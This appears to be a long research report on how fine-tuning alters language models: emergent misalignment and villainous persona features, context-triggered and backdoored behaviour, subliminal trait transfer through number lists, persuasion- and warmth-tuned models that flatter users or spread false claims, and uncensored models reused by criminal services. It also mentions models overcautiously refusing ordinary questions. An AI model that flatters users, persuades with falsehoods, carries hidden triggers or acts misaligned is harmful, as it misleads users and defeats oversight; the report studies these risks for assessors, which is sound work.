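The leading explanation is that language models learn to represent different kinds of speaker, because their first training text contains the words of nurses, lawyers, swindlers, film villains and many others. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the model more like a speaker who would knowingly give it. Someone who would knowingly give a customer bad advice about brakes would also give bad advice about money and marriage, so the change spreads to every subject. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. This explanation also fits the teaching experiment, since a helpful person can supply flawed code to a teacher who wants it.

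Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. They compared the features before and after training on wrong answers and picked out those that had become more active. One that stood out responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this feature artificially to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour, almost completely in those trained on insecure code and less in those trained on bad legal advice. The feature's activity also distinguished affected models from unaffected ones.

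Wang and colleagues found separate evidence using reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for giving wrong answers. The model received only scores and no examples of bad behaviour, yet it became broadly misaligned. Scores probably carry too little information to teach a model a whole villainous character, which suggests that the character was already available in the model. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

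Safety training does not seem to be the cause. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a Qwen model that had not been instruction-tuned, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models, all open-weight. Strengthening single features in models that had been well behaved produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for text that might have given rise to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthened features are only part of the explanation, because harmful training also weakens others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that switching these back on can restore good behaviour,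 although weakening them in a normal model often does little to make it misaligned.

The persona account does not yet let anyone predict, from a dataset alone, whether training on it will change a model's behaviour broadly, or how strongly. Betley and colleagues still describe the cause as an open question.

### Small doses and quick repairs

Even in the original experiment, four out of five answers from the tuned GPT-4o were acceptable. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

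The misalignment also looked easy to repair. OpenAI reports that training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code brought its rate of misaligned answers back to 0% on the test questions. Mixing in good data from the start also seemed to work. Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. Few developers train on data with that much insecure code, so on this evidence a developer could treat the problem as unimportant in practice.

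Dubiński and colleagues checked whether the good data had removed the behaviour or only hidden it. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, and asked the usual open questions. They then repeated the questions, using a system prompt to tell the model to put its answer into a template as Python text. This made the format resemble the training data.

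| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the Python format when only 5% of the examples were insecure code. The team observed the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, so the pattern is not unique to OpenAI's models or training service.

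Training on good data after the bad data worked much better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in only 0.41% of cases with the Python format and about 0.1% without it. Gulati and Raval also found that further training on harmless data greatly reduced their model's misalignment but did not remove it.

### Behaviour that appears only in certain contexts

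In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. It also matched the original model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark on misconceptions, so a standard check would have found nothing wrong.

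People can create this sort of behaviour on purpose by training in a backdoor, which makes a model act normally until a trigger, such as a particular word, appears. Betley and colleagues made models that were misaligned only when the trigger was in the user's message. In the recipe and Python experiments, a regularity in the training data became the trigger without anyone choosing it.

Rare behaviour and conditional behaviour call for different remedies. If a model misbehaves in a share p of its answers to a given question, the chance that n answers all come back clean is

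(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives a harmful answer to a question 1% of the time, fifty sampled answers will all be clean about 61% of the time, but three hundred will all be clean only about 5% of the time. A tester who takes enough samples is therefore likely to detect rare behaviour. If the behaviour is conditional, however, the rate of harmful answers may be zero for every question on the tester's list and 8.7% for one that is missing from it. Sampling the listed questions more often would not detect the behaviour.

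A tester who has the training data can do better by including some questions that share its subject, format, system prompt and typical phrases. Such questions would have exposed the fish recipes and the Python cases. They are much less likely to expose a deliberate backdoor, because its trigger may occur in a handful of examples among thousands. Anyone who downloads a model without its data cannot use this method.

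Some attempts to prevent misalignment create new contexts that trigger it. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction to the flawed examples that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, in the hope that the model will not behave that way unasked. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on answers modelled on Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model identified as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a certain format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut the rate to almost nothing in most runs when the test had no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included the instruction. An instruction with the opposite meaning also triggered the behaviour in some models. Inoculation prompting often lowers misalignment overall, but whoever uses it has to test the model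 with the training instruction and variants of it.

### Subliminal learning

All the training sets so far contain something that an expert with enough time could find. Betley and colleagues built one with almost nothing to find. They instructed GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue lists of numbers, and deleted the instruction from the 14,927 resulting examples. A fresh copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on these examples gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same layout as the training data. The lists still contained a clue, because 666 and 911 occurred often.

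Subliminal learning is the passing of a trait from one model to another through data that show no sign of the trait. Cloud and others described it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. A model, the teacher, receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
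3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the original model, the student, is fine-tuned on the remaining lists without ever receiving the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names the cat more often than it did before training. Cloud and others found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. They also had other language models search the lists for the hidden preference, and none identified it. A liking for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a backdoor passed from teacher to student in the same way.

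The transfer requires the teacher and the student to share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) attributes this to accidental connections in the teacher's weights that have nothing to do with the meaning of "cat" or of any number. Through these connections, the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student that starts with the same weights has the same connections, so learning to produce those numbers also pushes it towards cats. A different model has different connections, so training it on the same numbers does not have this effect.

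To test whether accidental connections cause the transfer, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaning. They do not claim this proves that accidental connections are the only cause, but the result explains why reading the data fails, since the data contain no hidden message about cats that a cleverer reader could decode without the model.

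Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the adapter's rank, was strongest at intermediate ranks, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the default system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. They saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe report Llama 3.1 8B students that chose the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples per animal, compared with Nief and colleagues' 10,000, and searched for effective training settings, which may explain the difference.

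The student may also pick up only part of the teacher's attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. Students of the cat-lovers named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, and students of the cat-haters did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson. An image generator also drew cats somewhat more often when it used a cat student to interpret its prompts.

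These 2026 experiments used models with two to eight billion parameters. The main evidence for larger models is still the work by Cloud and others with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains these models, so outsiders cannot check whether the limits Nief and colleagues found apply to them.

### Training on another model's outputs

Developers routinely have one model write the training data for another because it is cheaper than paying people. A common but risky arrangement is to have a tuned version of a model write examples for a fresh copy of the same model. If the tuned version has an unwanted trait, the copy may acquire it through examples unrelated to the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Finding nothing wrong in the text is therefore not enough. The developer should also find out which model wrote the data, what it had been tuned on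 and what system prompt it was given, although the system prompt leaves no trace in the dataset.

Choosing a teacher with a different starting model from the student's closes this hidden channel, as far as anyone has shown. It doesn't protect against visible flaws in the data, because bad medical advice can misalign a model whoever wrote it. Rewriting the data may also help. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal in experiments, but nobody has established how much rewriting a real dataset would need.

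Assessors should also test the student for any known problems in the teacher, such as flattering users, favouring a product or misbehaving after a certain phrase. These tests should use the system prompt from the student's training. A developer who knows nothing about the teacher cannot target tests in this way.

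## Models tuned to persuade, to agree or to keep company

A fine-tuned model can harm the people who talk to it even when it works exactly as its developer intended. A developer may tune a chatbot to win arguments, agree with its users or act as an affectionate companion, and every message it writes may be polite and lawful. Its users may still come to believe something false, vote differently, or follow bad advice because the chatbot endorsed it in a friendly tone.

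Content filters miss this kind of harm because they look for text in categories such as hate, threats or instructions for violence, and a polite argument for cutting fuel tax fits none of them. A stricter filter would not help, because an honest campaigner and a covert influence operation can send identical messages. The harmful-response rate does not reveal the harm either, because the users of these models make ordinary requests. An assessor has to measure how the model affects people's opinions, or at least how accurate it stays when people want it to agree.

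### Training for persuasion

The largest measurements of political persuasion come from three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

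The team tried two kinds of training for persuasion. In the first, they fine-tuned a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to act as a reward model, scoring each possible reply by how far it would be likely to move the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score.

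| Change | Added persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama-3.1, small and large) | 0.26, not distinguishable from zero |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (the same models) | 2.32 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's original training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points from it on average. Their developers' own training could make a larger difference, as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

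Given these results, an assessor needs to test the whole system that people will talk to, not one model file at a time. The method that worked did not alter the chatbot's weights. Testing the small Llama model alone would have shown an effect of 6 points and missed the other 3, which came from a second model. That model sends no messages to users, so a content filter would have no text from it to check.

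Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. The reward model lowered that share by 2.2 points, and the share was 12.5 points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. Of the eight strategies the team put into the models' instructions, arguing with facts and evidence was the most persuasive. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

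The false claims were probably a by-product of how the models persuaded people, which was by filling conversations with checkable claims. The conditions that produced the most claims tended to produce less accurate ones. When the team told a large Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is useful to an assessor because a fall in accuracy is much easier to measure than a change of opinion.

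### Chatbots against skilled people

Ordinary commercial models can already persuade people better than experts can, without any extra tuning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people in text chats about political issues. The researchers were from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The models' persuasive effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary members of the public, 5.6 points larger than that of the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points larger than that of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

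Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. But when the AI wrote messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage comes from the volume of information it can deliver.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

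The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Models with a political leaning

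Fine-tuning can also give a model a political outlook without any instruction to persuade. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to turn GPT-3.5 Turbo into "RightWingGPT" and "LeftWingGPT". RightWingGPT was trained on 31,848 pieces of text from conservative magazines and writers, and its answers moved to the right on four political orientation tests. Far less data may be enough. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) states that two to three dozen instruction pairs can shift a model's alignment.

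The names of those two models showed their leaning. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, describe a case that is harder to notice. They trained GPT-4.1 on left-leaning or right-leaning answers to economics questions. The training answers were factually defensible and passed moderation, and the model kept its general abilities. But as with insecure code, the training also affected other subjects, shifting the model's answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste in the same direction. Training on workplace HR policies or practical finance questions had similar effects. Some outputs were extreme, including endorsements of political violence.

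Graham and colleagues also found that putting some of the training examples in the original model's prompt indicated which way fine-tuning would shift its views. Fine-tuning shifted them further than prompting did, so the method underestimates the size of the change, but a developer can use it as a warning sign before paying for a training run.

A chatbot's political leaning can influence its users. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who talked with a politically biased model were more likely to move towards its position than people who talked with a neutral one, even when that position went against their own party. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that three general-purpose models that favoured Joe Biden moved American participants towards him after five exchanges, although nobody had tuned them to do so. The experiments on tuning measured models' answers,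 while these measured people's opinions. It is reasonable to infer that a model like Graham and colleagues' would also move its users, but the experiments did not test this directly.

### Warmth and accuracy

Companies that offer companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.ai, want them to sound like friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects accuracy in a preprint titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Nature published the study in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth.

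The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B up to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They tested each model before and after tuning on questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some versions of the questions added a remark about the user's feelings, a mistaken belief, or both.

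| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the subject, so 7 more percentage points is a large increase. The study's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. In one example, a user who feels low suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

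Standard tests showed almost none of this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well on broad knowledge and arithmetic, apart from one drop in the smallest model.

To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models had error rates ranging from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. So training on the conversations was not enough to cause the damage, at least in those three models, the smallest of which has 32 billion parameters.

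For smaller models, the cause is less clear. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three models of about eight billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, using the original replies in one version and warm rewrites in another. The table shows the share of correct answers on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

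| Model and test | Before tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurred without any added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual questions. Both teams may be right, since small models seem to lose accuracy when trained on this data, whatever its tone, while the larger models in the Nature study lost accuracy only when the tone was warm. Training a large model on the original replies would help to settle the question, but neither team did this.

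The results of a second experiment by Shi and colleagues fit their title less well. They trained the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, which removed most of the general damage. Uniform warmth still lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%. Every model scored better when its tone varied by subject, with warmth kept for emotional support, than when it was uniformly warm.

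Warmth training may also weaken refusals. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that generic warmth training made two of four small models more likely to comply with harmful requests on one test, which did not happen to the models in the Nature study. They then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the replies were warm but calming. Models trained on this version stayed warm and complied less often than the original models on both safety tests. The size of the improvement is uncertain because one test counts any answer without refusal wording as harmful.

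### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), explains how the update got through testing.

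The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of replies users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet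 part of that process.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good quantitative results and decided to launch. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said that launching was the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

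The A/B test was a poor safeguard because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. It also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had already rewarded, so a model that had learned to get approval would score well. A developer who tests a companion model by asking users whether they enjoy it makes the same mistake. OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone within about a day, which the maker of an open-weight model cannot do.

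### Trials with human participants

The most direct test of influence is a randomised trial. The assessor recruits participants, records their opinions, and assigns them at random to talk with the tuned model, the starting model or a chatbot that discusses something neutral. Everyone then answers the same questions again, immediately and preferably also some months later. The comparison with the starting model matters most, because it shows what the tuning added. (Trials with people can also measure dangerous technical help, a separate use that belongs with worst-case testing.)

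Such trials need many participants because the effects are small compared with the differences between people. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the spread of people's final answers after allowing for their earlier ones. With a spread of 20 points, detecting the 2.3 points that the reward model added takes about 1,200 people per group. Detecting the 0.43 points from personalisation takes almost 35,000. A trial with 100 people per group can reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points, so finding nothing in a trial of that size is weak evidence.

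In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying two groups of 1,200 people for twenty minutes each would cost roughly £10,000, before the recruitment platform's fees and the researchers' time. That is affordable for a company but not for most hobbyists who publish an adapter.

Paid volunteers also differ from the public in that they will spend around a quarter of an hour on a political chat, which most people scrolling through a feed would not do. A single conversation reveals little about a companion model, because its possible harms, such as dependence or withdrawal from friends, would take months to develop. Trials can also produce dangerous material. The AI Security Institute does not share most of its transcripts, partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on conversations labelled with their effect on opinions,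 as the 2025 experiments had shown.

### Tests without participants

Accuracy under emotional pressure is much cheaper to check. The assessor takes questions with known answers and asks each one plainly, with an expression of sadness or anger, and with a mistaken belief. Let E(c) be a model's error rate when its questions come with context c. The extra damage that the tuning does in that context is

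[E_tuned(c) − E_start(c)] − [E_tuned(plain) − E_start(plain)]

For sadness in the Nature study, subtracting the plain result gives 11.9 − 7.4, or 4.5 points. This separates a general loss of accuracy from a weakness that appears when users are upset. The test takes a few thousand prompts and needs no participants.

Shi and colleagues built a larger version, EMOFACT, which puts 1,664 questions into sad, angry, happy and desperate messages. The emotional messages made models somewhat more honest, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of six cases. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering their medical question. An assessor therefore has to read some of the wrong answers to tell whether a model is flattering users or being overcautious. Questions with known answers also leave out much of what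 people ask a companion, such as whether to leave a partner.

Long simulated conversations can cover more of these cases. One language model plays a user with a given character and problem, the tuned model replies over dozens of turns, and a judge scores whether the tuned model gives in. The simulated user can repeat a false claim, get upset or threaten to leave, which can reveal whether a model that resists at first gives in later. If the product remembers earlier chats, the simulation should include that memory, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

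Simulating users mainly takes computing time and the work of writing realistic characters. The results depend heavily on the test's design. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes a test in which ten models faced increasingly insistent users in medical conversations. That test ranked the models differently from another sycophancy test. A simulated user also can't become lonely or dependent, so these conversations show how the model behaves but not how it affects a real person.

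### Persuasion and warmth as ordinary aims

Many people would object to treating these models as suspect. Politicians, charities and doctors try to change minds every day, and most customers prefer a friendly service to a cold one. The same skill that moved political opinions also raised money for Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. People may also knowingly choose a partisan source. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. Both bots judged most headlines correctly.

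Some measurements support this view. Effects on opinion shrink a great deal within months. Commercial models persuade well without special tuning, so a new persuasion-tuned model may add little to what a campaign can already do. The work on varied tone and calming replies suggests that developers can avoid at least some of the problems caused by warmth.

The view is weakest on accuracy. Open argument is easier to defend if listeners can recognise false claims, and participants in the 2026 experiments mostly could not. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. If tuning makes a model less accurate, an assessor can count that as a defect without taking a position on the cause the model argues for.

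Consent is harder to measure. The participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and people who meet a campaign's chatbot online may not know either. Labelling the chatbot would address the objection about deception, but it may not reduce the chatbot's influence. In earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, messages labelled as AI-generated were no less persuasive than unlabelled ones.

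## Useful models that also serve abuse

Some models have a skill that can be used for both legitimate work and abuse. A chatbot that never refuses will help a novelist write a murder scene and a fraudster write a fake message from a bank. An image adapter that reproduces an actress's face could be used by her own film studio, or by a stranger who wants to make pornography of her. A model that predicts how mutations affect a virus could help vaccine researchers, but it could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. All of these models work as intended, so an assessor who only tests whether they work cannot predict which releases will lead to abuse.

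When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale (2023) agree in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, and argue that this makes models harder to govern than social media posts. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but a model's harm also depends on how people use it. For example, a stranger can connect it to software that publishes its output automatically.

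Assessors can't observe future use, so they have to infer it from public information. A hub page usually gives the model's name, a description and a download count, and sometimes example outputs, the training data and requests from users.

### Assistants without refusals

People call a chatbot "uncensored" if it doesn't refuse requests, usually because somebody removed its refusals on purpose. They may have trained the model further on data without refusals, edited its weights directly, or merged it with a model that was already uncensored.

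People have good reasons to want such a model. Ordinary chatbots sometimes decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Novelists write about violence and sex, security researchers attack their own systems to find vulnerabilities, and doctors need to discuss overdoses. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 11,598 models as uncensored and searched their tags and descriptions for words that indicated a purpose.

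| Purpose indicated in the listing | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Attacking computer systems | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Many models appear in more than one row. Lin and colleagues call all ten purposes malicious, but that label is too broad because the list includes medical advice and fiction for adults.

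### How many there are

Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models by June 2024, and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so Lin and colleagues could not test them all and instead looked at how the models were related. A model is probably uncensored if its maker trained it from an uncensored model on a dataset of toxic answers, even if its description doesn't mention safety.

The team collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and drew a graph linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. They labelled 2,436 models by hand, half of them uncensored, and trained a neural network to label the rest. The network turns each listing into a vector of numbers h, and then combines the vectors of neighbouring entries in the graph:

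h′ᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here v is the model being classified, u runs over its neighbours, W is a table of learned weights, and αᵥᵤ is the attention weight the network gives each neighbour. A final step turns h′ᵥ into a label. The network labelled 98.9% of the hand-labelled models correctly. The hand labels were based on descriptions, so the team also gave 55 harmful prompts to 106 models. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the others.

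The total of 11,598 overstates the number of models whose refusals somebody removed. About three-quarters are compressed copies of existing models, small enough to run on home computers. The list also includes models that never had refusals. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose base model released without safeguards, and it has almost 20 million downloads. Another is GPT-J, from which Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan. The average of 15,461 downloads per model is therefore a poor measure of demand for uncensored assistants. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

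A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers only models whose makers intentionally removed the safety training. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 89 originals appeared each month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that, when a new tool had automated the removal. GPT-5 classified the models and nobody checked its accuracy by hand, so these numbers are approximate.

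### From the model hub to criminal services

*Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, identified two uncensored models, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, behind services already on offer. But Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, older commercial models from OpenAI, were better than either at writing malicious code and phishing emails. Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with criminal requests, but doesn't make it good at carrying them out.

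Lin and colleagues traced the models in three places, starting with 853 web applications from directories of AI tools. Of these, 188 appeared to offer uncensored text. They identified the models behind 65 of the 188 by checking settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, and 52 of the 65 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Of those, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling. Some offered more than one of these. Nearly half of the 52 broke the licence of a model they used.

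One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged up to $99.99 a month. Press reports cited in the study describe role-play prompts on the site that involved child sexual abuse. The service had renamed two downloaded models, apparently to hide where they came from.

On GitHub, the team found 229 applications that used uncensored models. Most were ordinary tools for running a chatbot at home, and the 14 classed as malicious offered adult role-play or stories. The team then searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned the models by name. Twenty of these promoted applications such as WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that was said to run on GPT-J. In the others, experienced users taught beginners how to build their own applications.

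The study shows that criminals take models from public hubs, but not that most people use the models for crime, since most of the services it classified as malicious offered adult role-play. It probably also misses some criminal use, because a forum seller who renames a model, as Muah.AI did, won't appear in a search for the original name.

10a Labs later found 1,643 GitHub applications that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that their functions could serve legitimate or malicious purposes. Lin and colleagues had put the malicious share at 14 of 229, about 6%. The difference isn't evidence that abuse has become more common, because the two teams used different definitions, and one relied on human reviewers and the other on an AI classifier.

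The same release can be used for both legitimate work and abuse. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from a well-known hobbyist. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either this model or Venice's service, including chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one copy of WormGPT.

### Signs in an uncensored model's listing

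The name is the easiest thing to check. Lin and colleagues tested how well a search for words such as "uncensored" identified models that lacked refusals, in a hand-labelled set where half the models had none. The search was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model that read the whole listing was right 85% of the time. Neither method was tested on predicting what people will use a model for, which is much harder.

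A model's name can also make it seem more harmful than it is. Hawkins and colleagues ran toxicity tests on a Llama-2 variant that had been tuned to remove refusals and had "uncensored" in its name. It was hardly more toxic than Llama-2 had been before Meta's safety work.

Descriptions are more informative about use. When Lin and colleagues compared malicious web services with the models behind them, the purpose in the model's listing closely matched the service in 85% of cases. However, the comparison started from known malicious services, so it doesn't show how many models with such descriptions end up in one, which an assessor would need to know when looking at a new upload. An honest security firm's description would also mention hacking. WhiteRabbitNeo publishes models for offensive security and presents its product as a tool for security professionals, yet the example prompts on its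 home page included a request for help flooding a website with traffic.

Training data are a stronger sign of whether a model's refusals have been removed, because a dataset made by deleting every refusal has an obvious purpose. But only 637 of the 11,598 models listed any datasets. Some of those were trained on a mix of coding, role-play and medical material, so even a full list may not narrow a model down to one use.

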